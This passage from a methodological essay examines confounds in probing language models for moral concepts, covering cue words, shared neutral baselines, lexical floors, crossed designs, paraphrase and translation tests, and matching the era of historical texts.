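Most of these features depended on the word "morally". In one dictionary, their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral prompts, most of which ended in "is typically". Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" instead raised activation to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered it to 0.007.

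The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases about things like harvests activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. "Ethically" produced about four-fifths of the response to "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly any effect. A probe trained on last-token hidden states could have the same problem, because the last token may be the cue word.

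Using the same cue word on both sides of a contrast removes that word as a difference between them, but it can still change what the hidden states contain. In 12 of the 14 dictionaries, when every prompt included "morally", more features separated moral pairs from other normative pairs than separated one group of non-moral norms from another. Without the cue, this was true in only three. The word may bring out a moral distinction, or it may fit moral phrases better than the others. Li and colleagues ended every action with "is morally", so their results describe hidden states with that cue present. A researcher who wants to apply her probe to ordinary prose should test it without any cue.

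The dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

### How the first search overstated moral content

The components looked much more moral in the first search, on the 73 moral and 32 neutral pairs, than in the later tests. Liga and colleagues attribute this to three mistakes that could also affect probing studies.

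In a comparison of raw effects in one model, 442 of 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. But almost every head showed this pattern, with effects on moral pairs averaging 2.25 times those on neutral pairs, so the test mostly measured this overall difference. Dividing each head's effect by the total removed that difference. In a probing study, moral texts might likewise shift hidden states further in every direction, so a researcher should compare the shift along the probe direction with the shift along other directions.

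The control prompts also had different frames. The normative ones ended in "is morally", as the moral prompts did, but the neutral ones didn't. In the first search, 3.9 to 18.4 times as many features separated moral prompts from neutral ones as separated them from other normative ones. The different endings may explain this gap, so it doesn't show that most of the features represent norms in general. For the heads, too, the overall difference nearly vanished when the comparison pairs were about other norms and had the same ending. The average effect on moral pairs was then 1.03 times the effect on the others.

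Finally, the researchers had evaluated the components on the same pairs they used to select them. Heads chosen for large effects on some moral pairs will look good on those pairs partly by chance. They may also slightly favour other moral pairs, because any two sets of pairs involve the heads a little differently. The researchers therefore selected heads on half of the new moral pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated the procedure with the other normative pairs. With the cue, heads selected on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads selected on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by a factor of 1.01. A probing study makes the same mistake if it chooses the best layer on its test texts. It also needs the reverse comparison, because a direction built from any set of texts tends to favour similar texts.

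### Six moral directions with a shared part

Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions of six probes, one for each of the five moral foundations and one for liberty. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, using hidden states averaged over all tokens. In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between pairs of directions was 0.26. If each direction consists of a part shared by all six and a part of its own, the shared part makes up about 26% of its squared length.

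Six non-moral probes, trained the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had a mean cosine of 0.013. Each reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the low cosine. The moral directions therefore share something that the directions for these six unrelated concepts do not.

A further comparison shows how much the choice of neutral texts matters. When the six non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral statements, the mean cosine of their directions rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. A difference of means makes the reason easy to see. Let u₁ and u₂ be the average hidden states for two concepts and q the average for the shared neutral pool, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. The directions are u₁ − q and u₂ − q, and their cosine is

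|q|² / (|u₁|² + |q|²) = 0.5

The two concepts have nothing in common, but both directions contain −q. If each concept has its own neutral texts, and the averages of those texts are also at right angles, the cosine is 0.

The same problem weakens a replication on 30 published moral vignettes. The mean cosine was 0.42 to 0.62 across the layers of a larger model. The author attributes this to having only five vignettes per foundation, but the test also used a shared neutral baseline, which can produce a positive cosine on its own.

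Emotional charge could also explain what the moral directions have in common, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal or degradation are usually more upsetting than their neutral partners, so all six moral directions may include the same vector for emotional charge. The non-moral probes can't rule this out, because only the sentiment probe was about emotion, and we wouldn't expect a probe for tense or number to share an emotional component with it.

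The missing control would be a set of emotional but non-moral contrasts, such as grief after an illness, fear in a storm and joy at a reunion, each with its own matched neutral texts. If their directions also had a mean cosine near 0.26, emotion could account for the common part. If the mean cosine were near zero, the case for a moral component would be much stronger.

### Whether the two studies conflict

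Liga and colleagues find that attention heads process moral and other norms alike, while Reblitz-Richardson finds that moral directions share a component that non-moral directions lack. These findings can both be true because the studies measure different things. Liga and colleagues mainly compared better and worse versions of an act and measured which heads changed the verdict, so their test concerns v in the notation above. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral and neutral sentences and measured what the hidden states contained, which concerns m + n + e.

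Liga and colleagues also calculated difference-of-means directions between acceptable and unacceptable phrases, separately for moral pairs and for other normative pairs. The cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model, which suggests that models represent acceptability in largely the same way across norms. These values aren't directly comparable with 0.26, because the models, texts and methods differ. Still, a model could use a shared representation for "acceptable" while also encoding whether the matter is moral, and the success of Liga and colleagues' classifiers is evidence for that.

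The studies would conflict only if the part shared by the six moral directions had to be specifically moral. But the non-moral probes did not include prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, so the shared part could be n, the judgment of conduct by any norm. One test would be to train probes for those four norms, each against its own matched neutral sentences, and compare their directions with the six moral ones. If the moral directions were as close to the others as to one another, the shared part would be normative or emotional. If they were closer to one another, some of it would be moral, or at least tied to something moral texts share, such as harm to other people.

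### A table of rivals

In both studies, the most informative controls were texts for which the concept and a rival explanation predict different results. A researcher can plan such controls before she writes or collects any texts. She lists every rival she can think of and, for each one, identifies two texts that a probe would rank differently if it tracked the rival instead of the concept. She then writes down which text should score higher in each case, rather than which texts should pass the probe's threshold, since that threshold may not carry over to a new kind of text.

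For the hypothetical probe for impartial concern, the table might look like this. All the texts are invented.

| Rival | Should score higher if the probe reads impartial concern | Should score lower | Prediction if the probe reads the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any moral content | A plea to feed hungry people in an enemy country | A plea to feed the writer's hungry neighbours | About equal |
| Etiquette | "Seat the foreign guests in the shade, because the heat hurts them as it hurts us" | "Seat the foreign guests in the shade, because good manners require it" | About equal |
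| Self-interest | "Feed the prisoners, because hunger is as bad for them as for us" | "Feed the prisoners, because they will work harder for us" | About equal |
| Outsiders as a topic | An appeal on behalf of migrants | A table of migrant numbers with a short commentary | About equal |
| Emotional charge | A dry clause giving foreigners the same claim to compensation | A grieving letter about the writer's own son | Order reversed |
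| Approval by readers today | A father gives his savings to children abroad and leaves his own with little | A father spends his savings on his daughter's schooling | Order reversed, if most readers side with the second father |
| Equality | A plea to spare prisoners pain, with no claim that they are equals | A demand for equal votes among members of the writer's guild | Order reversed |
| Modern prose | An abolitionist speech from 1840 | A pamphlet from 2015 saying that refugees' suffering is no concern of ours | Order reversed |
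| The word "morally" | "A stranger's hunger is as bad as our own" | "Morally, we owe strangers nothing" | Order reversed |
| Rights vocabulary | "Their children feel the cold as ours do" | "The dignity and rights of our nation come first" | Order reversed |
| Mention of the idea | A writer argues that foreigners' pain counts | A writer reports that argument in order to reject it | About equal |

Her original dataset could not test several of these predictions, because modern prose, rights vocabulary and readers' approval go with its labels almost throughout.

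Some rivals are always present when the concept is. A text that shows concern for outsiders has to refer to them in some way, though a text can also mention outsiders without showing concern for them. The researcher should therefore include outsiders in her negative texts too. If she can't find any pair of texts that separates a rival from the concept, she has either made the rival part of her definition or given the probe too specific a name.

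The table may also reveal a gap in the definition, as with the writers who claimed that slavery benefited the enslaved. Their passages are positive examples if the concept requires only professed concern, but negative examples if the writer must also accept that other people's interests limit what his own group may do to them. The researcher has to choose between these definitions before she sees any scores, because afterwards she could present either result as a success.

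She should also decide how large a difference will count. For instance, for each rival that predicts equal scores or the reverse order, she might require the text she expects to score higher to do so in at least 80 of 100 pairs. People who don't know the intended labels should then check the pairs, as the five annotators did, and she should drop any pairs on which they disagree with her.

The most useful negative texts for training resemble the positive ones in everything except whose interests count. She could adapt the idea of twins. In a hypothetical pair, a tannery is poisoning wells in both the writer's town and the next one, and the council moves it "to protect the people here" or "to protect the people there". Both texts are moral, mention both towns and describe the same harm and remedy. They differ in only one word, but a probe could still succeed by detecting "here" and "there".

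## Keeping wording and style the same on both sides

When two texts match as closely as the tannery pair, the one or two words that can differ may predict the label perfectly. A researcher therefore has to keep the style the same on both sides and also prevent those words from predicting the label.

### Writing and checking pairs

The simplest way to match two texts is to write one of them, mark the part that carries the concept, and rewrite only that part. The same person should write both versions. They should agree in:

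- length, counted in tokens
- syntax, such as tense and the order of clauses
- register, so that both are formal petitions or both are chatty letters
- animacy, meaning whether the text is about living beings or things
- sentiment, or how pleasant the events are
- their last few words, if the hidden state comes from the last token

Animacy is easy to overlook. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) warns that a probe may only detect whether a sentence is about "a person or a circuit". Sentiment is the hardest to match, because kind acts are usually more pleasant to read about than cruel ones. Researchers can't remove this difference from every pair, but they can balance it across the dataset. In half of the pairs, the text showing impartial concern could describe the less pleasant events, such as a week nursing sick foreigners instead of a week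 on the beach.

Words that carry a moral verdict by themselves, such as "cruel" or "noble", go on a blocklist, and a script rejects any pair that contains one. Reblitz-Richardson ran several automatic checks on 200 hand-curated pairs. The two texts of a pair could differ in length by at most two words, and each had to have 8 to 20 words. Neither could contain any of 47 blocked words, such as "murder", "torture" or "stole". They also had to share at least 60% of their content words, which leaves out words like "the" and "to":

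overlap = shared content words / content words in the text that has more of them

"She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" has six content words. Replacing "protect" with "humiliate" keeps five of them, an overlap of 0.83. Changing three would lower the overlap to 0.5, which fails the check, so texts of this kind can differ in at most two content words. Passing the check while keeping a moral contrast that depended on more than one word took about five rounds of rewriting.

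Checks like these limit the size of a difference but not its direction. If the moral text were always two words longer, every pair would pass, yet anyone could pick out the moral text by counting words. So the researcher should also calculate the average signed difference over all pairs for each matched property.

She then measures what still differs by training separate classifiers on length, parts of speech, sentiment scores and word counts. Suppose that on 200 pairs these reach 51%, 54%, 67% and 72% accuracy. Length and parts of speech are well matched, but sentiment is not, so she should rewrite pairs until the sentiment classifier's accuracy is near 50%. The 72% from word counts is the lexical floor, which a probe has to beat before its accuracy can count as evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

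When she splits the data, she must keep both texts of a pair together. Otherwise the "protect" version might be in the training set and the "humiliate" version in the test set. The classifier would learn small positive weights for "parents", "younger" and "brother" from the moral text, which would push it to label the test text moral too. Across many separated pairs, this can lower accuracy below 50% and hide how well single words predict the label. Reblitz-Richardson kept pairs together when measuring the floor. The paper also scores the word-count classifier by its accuracy or one minus its accuracy, whichever is larger. This raises the floor slightly, since a classifier that guesses independently on 100 texts would then average about 54%.

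### How a swapped word becomes the label

When we subtract the word counts of one text in a minimal pair from those of the other, the shared words cancel. In the example, that leaves +1 for "protect" and −1 for "humiliate". If "protect" occurs only in moral texts, a classifier can identify the moral text in every pair that contains it by that word alone.

Hidden states behave in much the same way. The tokens before the swap have identical hidden states in both texts, because the model computes each one only from the tokens up to that point. If the researcher averages the hidden states over n tokens, the difference between the two texts is

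(1/n) × [(h for "protect" − h for "humiliate") + changes in the later tokens]

The term in round brackets includes every difference between the two words, such as how pleasant and how common they are, along with any moral difference. Only the changes in the later tokens must involve the rest of the sentence.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* compares four sets of pairs on OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers published versions from many points in training. The lexical floors come from single-word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. The probe accuracies are averages over all 16 layers after 36,000 training steps.

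| Pairs | Example of the change | Lexical floor | Probe accuracy | Training step at which the probe reached 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral, one loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2,000 |
| Moral or immoral, same verb | "protect" / "humiliate" | 0.63 | 0.77 | 5,000 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 0.59 | 0.77 | 6,000 |

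The probe reached 70% earlier when the floor was higher. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model separates moral vocabulary from neutral vocabulary within its first 1,000 steps. This is narrower than the conclusion we might draw from the top row alone, that the model learns morality in that time.

The pairs in the top row come from a pool of 1,200, not all of which are one-word swaps. In one example from *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the moral sentence is about offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, and the neutral one is about offering directions to someone lost in a new city. The sentences differ in several words, and the storm makes one of them more dramatic. Helping a lost stranger is also a kindness, so the "neutral" label is doubtful. In an earlier version of the dataset, the probes for liberty and oppression gave unstable results until Reblitz-Richardson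 removed neutral sentences with unintended moral content.

### Pairs that keep the verb

The 200 pairs in the third row of the table keep the main verb and change milder words. They follow four constructions of 50 pairs each:

| Construction | Shared text | Moral | Immoral | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to … her younger brother | protect | humiliate | 0.64 |
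| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the … stranger | hungry | wealthy | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister … | safe | hurt | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the … prisoner | innocent | guilty | 0.57 |

Reblitz-Richardson calls these pairs compositional, because "protect" and "hungry" are supposed to become moral only in combination with the rest of the sentence. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which has almost none of the same contrast words. At the end of the model's training, the probe scored 0.848 on average and between 0.80 and 0.91 on each construction, while a word-count classifier scored 0.598. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the probe could not be recognising particular words, and that the model works out moral valence from context.

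The results support the first half of that conclusion. The probe can't depend on a list of words from its training texts, because most of the words that matter in the fourth construction are new. These new words also make word counts a weak comparison. If "safe" and "hurt" don't appear in a classifier's training texts, both get a weight of zero, so two texts that differ only in those words get equal scores. The word-count classifier's 0.598 mainly reflects how little vocabulary the constructions share. There is some overlap, since "protect" is on the moral side in both a motive pair and a role-reversal pair about whistleblowers.

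The second half doesn't follow, because word embeddings can generalise to new words without any context. A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Suppose one entry of the vector tracks pleasantness, with invented values of 0.8 for "protect", −0.9 for "humiliate", 0.9 for "safe" and −0.7 for "hurt". A classifier trained on "protect" and "humiliate" gives that entry a positive weight. It then ranks "safe" above "hurt" without having been trained on either word, and without any information about the lie, the secret or the sister. The blocklist doesn't prevent this, because words such as "humiliate", "hurt", "deprive" and "unwelcome" passed it.

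The target pairs are some evidence that the probe isn't just detecting pleasantness. In the published examples, the moral side has the less pleasant words, with "hungry" against "wealthy" and "shivering child" against "bored heir". A probe that learned pleasantness from the other three constructions should rank these pairs backwards, but the actual probe scored at least 0.80 on every held-out construction. A different kind of good-or-bad signal could still explain the result. "Hungry" and "shivering" often occur in writing about people who deserve help, and a static embedding can also encode that association.

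The paper reports no baseline that excludes this. The right baseline would average the static embeddings of all the words in each text, then train and test a linear classifier on the same constructions as the probe. If it reached 0.83, nearly all of the transfer could come from single words. If it stayed near 0.60, the evidence that transfer depends on context would be much stronger. Hidden states after the first layer could serve a similar purpose because they contain little context. They would also have to be averaged over all tokens, because the last token's hidden state contains little about earlier words at that depth.

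Two other results in the paper are relevant but don't settle the question. At the start of training, transfer was 0.55, about chance. We would expect this on either explanation, because a model's embeddings carry no meaning at that point. As training went on, accuracy within the constructions became highest in the middle layers. This suggests that later processing adds something to the embeddings, but we can't tell how much without knowing the accuracy for the embeddings alone.

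### Crossed designs

A researcher can also write texts in which no single word goes with the label. One of the role-reversal pairs is about an amendment "to protect the whistleblowers" or "to expose the whistleblowers". Adding embezzlers gives a crossed design:

| | the whistleblowers | the embezzlers |
|---|---|---|
| **protect** | moral | immoral |
| **expose** | immoral | moral |

Each of the four words now occurs once with each label. Take any score that adds up separate contributions from the words, f for the verb and g for the noun. The scores of the two moral texts add up to

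f(protect) + g(whistleblowers) + f(expose) + g(embezzlers)

and so do the scores of the two immoral texts. A difference of means is therefore exactly zero. AUROC is exactly 0.5, because for every comparison that the moral text wins there is a mirror-image comparison that it loses. This applies to word counts, pleasantness ratings and averaged static embeddings alike. If a linear probe on hidden states separates the four texts, the model must have combined the verb with the noun.

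The same method can repair the tannery pair. In a hypothetical version, every text begins by explaining that Alden lies north of a river and Brook lies south of it:

| | "to protect the people north of the river" | "to protect the people south of the river" |
|---|---|---|
| **"I live in Alden"** | own group only | impartial concern |
| **"I live in Brook"** | impartial concern | own group only |

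If the last sentence named the town instead, a probe could succeed by checking whether the same name occurred twice. The researcher would use many places and keep some for testing, so that the probe couldn't memorise combinations. Failure on such texts would be hard to interpret, because a small model might represent impartial concern in ordinary prose and still fail to infer who lives where.

She can also cross the concept with a whole style by writing every text both as a formal petition and as a plain letter. Suppose the average probe scores are 2.0 for petitions with impartial concern, 1.2 for letters with it, −0.4 for petitions without it and −1.2 for letters without it. Impartial concern raises the score by 2.4 on average, and formality raises it by 0.8. Style therefore moves the score a third as far as the concept does, even if the probe classifies nearly all the texts correctly.

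### Crossing framing with judgment

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, varied the framing of moral questions independently of their correct answers. The scenarios came from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, which are collections of everyday moral situations. Rule-framed questions asked whether an action was acceptable given some rule, and consequence-framed questions asked whether it was acceptable considering its effects on those involved. Each framing had 180 training texts for which the correct judgment was permissive and 180 for which it was prohibitive, making 720 in total.

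Shi trained one logistic regression to detect the framing and another to detect the judgment, both on the last token's hidden state, in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with judgment. Scores along the judgment direction correlated at 0.86 with judgment and 0.02 with framing. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.03 with each other. Results were similar in the other two models. Shi concludes that the models do not represent framing and judgment on a single scale of strictness.

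The design accounts for much of this independence. Because the two labels are uncorrelated, a score that correlates at 0.90 with framing can correlate with judgment at no more than √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.44. The correlations were also computed on the texts used to train the probes. With 3,584 weights and 720 texts, a probe can come close to reproducing its labels, and two sets of scores that reproduce uncorrelated labels will be nearly uncorrelated too. Crossing the labels therefore kept judgment out of the framing direction, but the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about how the models organise moral reasoning.

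Framing also had a confound that the crossing didn't remove, since each framing had its own standard wording. On held-out questions that used the same wording, the probe and a word-count classifier both reached 100%. Shi then wrote 32 test items with new wording:

| Method | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Counts using word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
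| Probe | 100% | 59.4% |
| Hand-picked list of framing words | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe's 59.4% accuracy is 19 correct out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The probe scored higher than the word counts, and Shi takes this as a sign that it generalises beyond the training wording, but the evidence is weak with so few items.

Shi also left out one source at a time during training. The probe scored 90% or more on three of the four held-out sources, but 51.7% on the deontology part of ETHICS, where questions in both framings begin with "Given that". This suggests that the probe relied on how the questions opened. Shi reports accuracy but not AUROC, so a threshold that didn't carry over to the new source could also explain the low score. Shi acknowledges that the framings are not balanced within each source, so the probe could learn to recognise the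 source instead of the framing.

A better design would pair each framing with every source and every opening phrase. One of Shi's test items comes close. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Both versions of the item begin with "Given that", and the question in both is whether it is acceptable to give the drug to the older patient. One version mentions the first-come-first-served rule, and the other mentions the extra years the child would live. A few hundred items like this would be a much stronger test than the 720 standard questions.

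When Shi added the framing direction to the hidden states, the models' judgments shifted about as much as when the question was reworded into the other framing. A direction that represents only the standard wording could have the same effect. The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain, because one table gives +2.03 for permissive rule-framed questions and another gives −1.08, apparently at the same layer and strength. On neutral prompts, scores along the direction didn't correlate with the style of reasoning the model used (r = −0.06). Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, not that they reason from rules or from consequences.

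### Paraphrase and translation as tests

A paraphrase test checks whether a probe's scores stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The researcher rewrites both sides of each held-out pair under the same instructions, replacing the contrast words too. People who don't know the labels then confirm that each text still belongs on its side. The researcher should report the average gap between the two sides' scores as well as AUROC. If the gap were 2.4 on the original pairs and 0.8 on the paraphrases, two-thirds of it would have depended on the original wording. An earlier study found poor agreement between probe predictions for reworded ETHICS scenarios, which shows that probes can fail this test.

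*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* lists three standard controls: testing on held-out words, on paraphrases, and on pairs that separate the label from surface features such as length. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer between constructions makes the held-out words and the surface-feature pairs unnecessary, and leaves paraphrases for future work. But a probe that tracked a general good-or-bad signal could also pass the test on held-out words. It might pass the paraphrase test too, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic, sentiment and emotional charge of the original.

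Translation changes the wording more thoroughly. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained probes for the virtue and vice sides of five moral foundations in English and in Chinese, using a Llama-3.1 model. They tested each probe on the other language and calculated

δ = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

Some concepts, such as the vices of sanctity, transferred well in both directions. Others transferred better in one direction than the other, with δ at about −0.28 for care and +0.30 for the virtues of sanctity. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap for care to the breadth of the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, which they think makes the Chinese concept of care harder for an English probe to detect.

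The dataset allows simpler explanations because the Chinese texts come from a different moral dictionary and are not translations of the English ones. There are 11,014 Chinese texts and 4,208 English ones, and the Chinese texts deal with different matters, such as greeting elderly neighbours or the integrity of party officials. The two dictionaries also sort some ideas differently. Refusing bribes, for example, counts as loyalty in the Chinese set but would normally count as fairness in English. Because δ compares accuracies, a gap could also reflect a threshold that suits one language better than the other. Translating the same pairs both ways and reporting AUROC would remove most of these problems.

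Even with perfect translations, a probe's transfer between languages rules out only a few rival explanations, mainly spelling, English grammar and the exact form of words. The probe could still be detecting the meaning of a single word, because a multilingual model may give "compassion" and its Chinese equivalent similar hidden states. Translation also preserves topic, pleasantness and emotional charge. If the researcher translated her original passages into modern Chinese, the old spellings would disappear, but one set would still be about plantations and the other about asylum.

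### Texts written by a language model

Researchers often have a language model write their pairs, since a dataset may need thousands. If people write one side and a model writes the other, a probe can learn to recognise the model's prose. The same can happen if a different model writes each side, or if one model gets different kinds of prompt for the two sides. Both sides therefore need the same model, settings and form of prompt, with only the description of the concept changed.

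To meet this condition, Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write both endings of each text from a single prompt. They asked for equal word counts and the same sentence structure, but the prompt's own example has seven words on one side ("I showed genuine compassion and gave money") and eight on the other ("I showed total indifference and gave a look"). Researchers therefore have to measure how well the endings match, even when the prompt requires a match. The prompt also required a word from the moral dictionary, such as "compassion", in the ending on that word's side, which adds a lexical cue to the data. Their best English probe sorted texts into ten classes with 65.6% accuracy. They compare this with a chance rate of 10%, but a word-count classifier would be a more useful baseline.

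Filtering only one side can also introduce differences, for example by favouring blander sentences. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the pool of 1,200 moral and neutral pairs from hand-written examples, and a language model then judged the quality of the neutral sentences. It's safer to apply every filter to both sides and drop the whole pair when either text fails.

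The same generator may still write the two sides in different styles. It may use gentler, longer sentences for compassionate characters, or soften callous characters because its developers trained it to avoid harmful content. In the hypothetical experiment, the researcher would run her classifiers for length, parts of speech and sentiment on the generated pairs, as she did on her own pairs. She would also test the probe on pairs written by people and by a second model, since a probe that depends on one generator's style should do worse on both.

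## Matching the era of the texts

When the same person or language model writes both texts in a pair, they come from the same period. Texts collected from archives and websites often come from different periods, as do the defences of slavery and the human-rights prose in the running example.

### How easy it is to date prose

A text's vocabulary is enough to date it roughly. Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, removed all dates, numbers and very common words from their texts. They divided history into ten-year spans and counted how often each word occurred in Wikipedia biographies of people alive in each span. They then dated each new text to the span whose word frequencies made its words most probable.

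They tested it on 345 short stories from a collection published between 1798 and 2008. The median error was 19 years and the mean was 22.9, compared with a mean of 37 for always guessing the middle of the range. The median error was 17 years on the separate stories they used to tune the method.

The method relied on subject matter, because the biographies were all recent prose and it couldn't have learned old spelling or grammar from them. "Wavelength" and "teleplay" were among the most useful words for dating biographies, while "goodness" and "morality" were among the least useful. Modernising the spelling of an old pamphlet, or deleting its moral vocabulary, would therefore leave much of the evidence about its date intact.

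The stories averaged about 14,000 words, and a 200-word passage contains far fewer clues to its date. But a probe for impartial concern wouldn't need to date passages so precisely, because an estimate that is off by 70 years is still good enough to distinguish 1840 from 2005. The probe could also use style, which the word counts mostly missed.

### Why moral stance goes with period

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* provides evidence that the moral associations of words change over time. The researchers used word vectors trained separately on the books of each decade from 1800 to 1999. They computed one average vector for virtue words and another for vice words, then measured how close a word such as "slavery" was to each. In the early 1800s "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. It moved towards vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s,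 while "democracy" moved from vice towards virtue.

These distances measure which words appear in similar contexts, not what an author believes. An abolitionist who calls slavery cruel and a slaveholder who denies that it is cruel both use the two words together. A probe can still exploit the association, whatever its cause.

Changes in values are harder to separate from changes in the archive. To study how AI systems might keep up with moral change, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 for *ProgressGym*. Religious content in these texts peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped sharply after the seventeenth, which the researchers connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But the mix of sources also changed from century to century. Their document counts and average lengths imply that legal texts make up about 69% of all the characters.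 A comparison of two centuries may therefore partly compare books with court records.

They also trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the texts of each of nine centuries. They report that these models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One possible reason is that all 18 started from Llama 3, which had already learned from present-day text. The models are therefore weak evidence that a language model takes on the values of the period it is trained on. The evidence from the texts themselves, which a probe learns from, is stronger.

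### Opposed texts from the same decade

In a matched-era contrast set, both sides of each contrast pair come from the same period. None of the historical studies in this section uses such a set to train a probe for a moral concept, so the procedure below applies the principles of matching to the running example. All figures in the procedure are hypothetical.

1. The researcher chooses a decade and a genre in which people published on both sides, such as American pamphlets about slavery from the 1840s.
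2. She dates each text by when its author wrote it, since a later edition may contain later wording or a modern introduction.
3. She cuts the texts into passages of equal length. Readers who can't see the author or title then label each passage.
4. She keeps equal numbers of passages with and without impartial concern in every combination of decade and genre.
5. She trains a date classifier on other texts and checks whether its estimates differ between the two labels.

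Reading each passage matters because the cause a pamphlet supports doesn't determine the content of every page. An abolitionist might spend several pages on how slavery lowers white workers' wages, and those pages show no concern for outsiders.

The date classifier can detect differences in style that the publication dates don't show. Suppose all the passages come from the 1840s, but the classifier dates those with impartial concern to 1858 on average and the others to 1843. The reformers may have adopted new words earlier than their opponents. A probe could then use modern-sounding prose as a clue even though the real dates match. The researcher could look for reformers who wrote in an older style and opponents who wrote in a newer one until the two averages agree.

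Texts from the same era can still differ in other ways, such as region. Most defences of slavery came from the American South, while many attacks on it came from the North or from Britain. Using speeches from a single debate, or letters to a single newspaper, would reduce this difference because both sides would address the same audience about the same events.

### Crossing era with stance

Matching within one decade keeps period out of the probe, but it doesn't measure how much an existing probe relies on period. For that, the researcher needs the two kinds of text missing from her original dataset, such as abolitionist speeches and modern pamphlets that dismiss the suffering of refugees. Call a text partial if it counts only the interests of the writer's own group. Suppose her original probe, the one with 97% accuracy, gives the four groups these hypothetical mean scores:

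| | Impartial | Partial | Effect of stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modern** | +2.0 | +1.1 | 0.9 |
| **Old** | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| **Effect of era** | 3.1 | 3.1 | |

Her original dataset contained only modern impartial texts and old partial texts, and their means are 4.0 apart. Era accounts for 3.1 of that gap, or 78%.

Suppose the scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is zero. The probe would correctly classify about 98% of texts like those in her original data. With equal numbers of texts from all four groups, its accuracy would be 56%, because it would label most modern texts impartial and most old ones partial.

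The probe has learned something about stance. If she compares only texts from the same period, AUROC is 0.74. Across all four groups it is 0.63, because this includes pairs of an old impartial text and a modern partial one, which the probe usually ranks in the wrong order. The same-period figure is the better measure of how well the probe ranks stance.

If the groups differ in size, she should average the group means rather than the scores of individual texts. With 450 texts in each of the two common groups and 50 in each of the two rare ones, the mean score would be 1.69 for all impartial texts and −1.69 for all partial texts. That gap of 3.4 is nearly four times the stance effect, because most of the impartial texts are modern.

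The effect of stance may also depend on the period. If the old impartial texts had scored −1.9 instead of −1.1, stance would have made a difference of 0.9 in modern texts and only 0.1 in old ones. The average of 0.5 would describe neither period, so she should report both differences.

She can also use the four groups to train a new probe. As in the other crossed designs, if each group has the same number of texts, period is no longer correlated with the label. Anything that correlates with stance in both periods, such as sympathetic descriptions of suffering, remains a confound.

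### Reversing the usual link

The rare groups may have too few texts for training but enough for a test. A test set with only modern partial and old impartial texts reverses the link between period and stance in her original data. With the scores above, the impartial texts would average 2.2 points below the partial ones. The probe's accuracy would be about 14% and its AUROC 0.06, whereas a probe that responded only to stance would do as well as before.

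If the effects of era and stance add up, the gap is their sum on the original data and the stance effect minus the era effect on the reversed data. She can therefore recover both from the two test sets:

stance effect = (4.0 − 2.2) / 2 = 0.9

era effect = (4.0 + 2.2) / 2 = 3.1

An AUROC near 0.5 on the reversed set could mean that the probe responds to neither era nor stance, or that the two affect its scores equally and cancel out. The result on the original data distinguishes these cases, because equal effects would add up there and produce a large gap in scores.

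### Training in one period and testing in another

Alternatively, the researcher could train a probe on opposed texts from the 1840s and test it on opposed texts from the 2010s, then do the reverse. Period hardly varies within either training set, so the probe can't gain much by learning to detect it. She would have to exclude modern books that quote abolitionist speeches, since otherwise the same sentences might appear in both periods.

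Suppose a probe trained on texts from the 1840s has an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out texts from that decade and 0.75 on modern ones. Some of what it learned transfers, which would be unlikely if it had learned only nineteenth-century vocabulary. If its accuracy on the modern texts is only 50%, its classification threshold is probably wrong for them.

A low AUROC would be ambiguous. Many abolitionists argued from scripture, while present-day writers often cite treaties and statistics, so the 1840s probe may have learned the grounds of the argument instead of the concern for outsiders. Or the language model may represent that concern differently in the two kinds of prose. A high AUROC in both directions is therefore more informative, although it could still come from a shared confound such as sympathy for victims.

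### Rewriting texts in the style of another period

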